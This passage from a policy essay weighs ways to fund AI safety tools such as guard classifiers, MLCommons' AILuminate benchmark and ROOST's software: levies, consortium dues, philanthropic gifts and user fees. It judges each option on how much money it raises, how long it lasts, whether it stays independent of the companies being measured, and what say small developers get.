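A company that gives away a safety tool also decides what the tool measures. If the tool is a classifier, the company chooses which harms and languages it covers and which examples to train it on. The company has little reason to spend money on detecting failures that would make its own models look bad, or on covering languages in which it has few customers.

Under a compulsory levy, the companies would still fund the tools but would no longer control how the money was spent. Suppose a government charged upstream developers 0.1% of their annual revenue from AI models. If that revenue came to $20 billion, the levy would raise $20 million a year, enough to build and maintain about nine tools like the one in the example. If developers passed on the whole charge, a small company that spent $1,000 a month on a commercial model would pay $1 more each month.

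The difficulty is deciding what to charge for. A levy on revenue would take little from a company that gives its weights away, even if thousands of small developers built on them. A charge for each download would raise money from those companies but penalize them for being open, and some might stop releasing their weights. The government could let companies maintain free tools instead of paying, but then the companies would again choose what to measure.

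A levy would also need a body to spend it. If the largest payers controlled that body, it would be no more independent than a voluntary scheme, and if ministers controlled it, they could divert the money. A separate fund with a fixed legal purpose and published decisions would reduce both risks, though it would take years to set up.

### A consortium whose members sit the test

MLCommons spreads the cost among companies that need a common measure. It has more than 125 members and falls under 501(c)(6), the US tax category for trade associations. MLCommons' *Get Involved* lists these charges for businesses and includes a notice that fees would rise from June 2025, so current charges may be higher.

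| Full-time employees | Joining fee | Yearly dues | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 or more | $90,000 | $90,000 | Yes |
| 10 to 499 | $18,000 | $18,000 | Yes |
| 0 to 9 | Free | Free | Not among the listed benefits |

Twenty large members would pay $1.8 million a year at those rates. The money supports all of MLCommons' work, including tests of computer hardware, so AILuminate also depends on sponsors. Dues are steadier than gifts because members get something in return every year, such as the right to submit results and help set a benchmark's direction.

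The conflict of interest is clear. MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* lists Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI among the organisations whose staff have worked on AILuminate, and their models are among those buyers most want to compare. The list also includes universities and groups such as RAND and SaferAI, which don't sell models.

Competing companies have good reason to stop one another from rigging the scores, but a weakness that suits them all is more likely to survive because none of them would gain by objecting. They might all prefer a lenient pass mark, a narrow list of harms, or results that leave out the models' names, as in the draft jailbreak benchmark.

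Small developers can take part but have little power. A team of three can join free if the board approves, and the AILuminate working group is open even to non-members. But a weekly one-hour meeting would take about 50 hours a year, more than the 43 hours the homework company might spend testing its first release with a coding agent and a ready-made plan. If the company joined and later hired its tenth employee, it would have to pay $18,000 a year to remain a member, and perhaps the joining fee as well.

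### Gifts from companies and foundations

Companies and philanthropies fund ROOST. Bloomberg Government's *Roblox Joins Tech Companies in New Fund to Protect Kids Online* (2025) put its starting funds at more than $27 million. François's *Launching ROOST* gives $28 million, and ROOST later reported $28.5 million "in funding and in-kind contributions". Some of the total may therefore be staff time, software or computing rather than cash.

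Besides Discord, Google, OpenAI and Roblox, ROOST's founding partners include the Knight Foundation, the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation and organisations linked to Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive. François doesn't say how much each gave, so outsiders can't tell whether ROOST could survive losing its largest donor.

Even so, ROOST started with about five times as much money as the Core Infrastructure Initiative had for three years, and it covers a narrower field. ROOST says the early money let it build tools instead of looking for donors. It has also taken on work that other sponsors dropped. In *ROOST in Review*, François (2025) describes how it revived orphaned projects, accepted donated code and wrote new software.

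A large first gift delays the question of who will pay to keep the tools running. If ROOST spent $7 million a year, $28 million in cash would last four years, until early 2029. Platformer noted that ROOST launched as large platforms were retreating from safety work, so the same companies may give less when the money runs out. Foundations also tend to prefer funding new projects to paying the running costs of old ones.

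ROOST has tried to limit its donors' influence. François stresses that it is not a corporate membership organisation, and in December 2025 it appointed its first board to keep it independent (ROOST, 2025). Companies still have a role in technical decisions, since François named Roblox as a co-chair of the planned technical committee. Their role matters less than it would at MLCommons, because ROOST doesn't grade its donors' chatbots. It would matter more if ROOST published rankings of guard classifiers, because its donors make several of them.

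### Charging the people who use the tools

Users could pay someone else to run a tool while the tool itself stayed free. On OpenRouter, the homework company could have Llama Guard 4 check its 40,000 texts a day for about $175 a month, assuming each text and the classifier's instructions total 800 tokens. That is affordable, and the company wouldn't need its own graphics card.

The fee covers OpenRouter's service and the computing, but an open licence usually lets a host sell access without contributing to the tool's upkeep. If hosts added 10% to the fee for the tool's maintainers, 1,000 companies like this one would raise about $210,000 a year, which would be useful but only about a tenth of the upkeep cost in the example.

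Certification could bring in more. If 400 developers each paid $5,000 a year for a certificate that schools trusted, the certificates would raise $2 million a year. But $5,000 is more than 30 times the computing cost of testing the homework company's first release. The smallest teams would go without, and schools might take the missing certificate as a sign that a product is unsafe.

Fees based on turnover would help, though they would bring in less from the companies that most need the service. The certifier would also depend on income from the developers it was judging, and could lose customers if it became known for being strict. Charging the buyers instead would weaken the incentive to be lenient. A thousand schools paying $200 each could jointly commission tests of the chatbots they were considering, and they would want to hear about the failures.

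### Four tests for a funding plan

The proposals do well on different tests.

| Source of money | Enough money? | Will it last? | Independent of those measured? | Do small developers have a say? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government | Yes, in a rich country | For a budget period, unless priorities change | Mostly | Only through consultation |
| Voluntary gifts of tools by upstream developers | Yes | Until the company's plans change | No | No |
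| Levy on upstream developers | Yes, at a low rate | While the law stands | Yes, if payers don't choose the tools | If the law reserves seats for them |
| Industry consortium | Probably, for a few benchmarks | While members see a benefit | Partly | They can join in, with little power |
| Companies and foundations together | Yes, at first | Unproven | Mostly, for tools that don't grade donors | Informally, through open development |
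| Users | Not from small teams alone | While customers stay | Only if buyers pay | Yes, for those who can afford it |

One way to combine these funding sources is to match each to the tools it suits. Independence matters most for benchmarks, so governments or a levy could pay for hidden prompts and judges. Upstream developers know their open models best, so they could supply a classifier with each one, and an independent body could publish the classifier's error rates. Companies and foundations could support review software like Coop, because donors have little to gain from skewing the results. Users would pay for hosting.

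This division uses each funder where its conflicts of interest do the least harm, but it leaves a small developer relying on four funders, any of which might stop paying. A single fund that governments, companies and foundations pay into would be simpler. A board with reserved seats for small developers would choose which tools to maintain. The fund would have to pay the small developers' representatives for their time, because a three-person company can't spare someone for free. However, one bad board or political quarrel could harm every tool at once.

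Under either plan, a funder could protect users against sudden closures by requiring an open licence, a year's notice before support ends and a reserve that covers a year's upkeep. In the example, even if the whole $2 million for upkeep were needed in a single year, the reserve would be $2,000 for each of the 1,000 developers.

If ROOST's founding companies renew their gifts once the first money runs out, voluntary funding may be enough, and a levy would be hard to justify. If they don't, or if more upstream developers stop updating their guard classifiers, the case for compulsory payment grows stronger.

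An independent group could check MLCommons' AILuminate benchmark for favouritism by testing the same 40 models, half of them from MLCommons members. If members' models consistently ranked higher on AILuminate than on the independent test, public money should replace members' money. Similar rankings would suggest that AILuminate doesn't favour members, but the group would also have to look for harms that AILuminate leaves out, because a test can be too lenient without favouring anyone.

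The case for user fees depends on what small teams would pay. A certifier could test this by offering 300 of them a certificate at $100, $500 or $2,000, choosing each team's price at random. If most teams accepted $500, fees could cover a substantial share of the tools' upkeep. If most refused even $100, someone else would have to pay, and small developers would need a seat on the board that doesn't depend on having paid.
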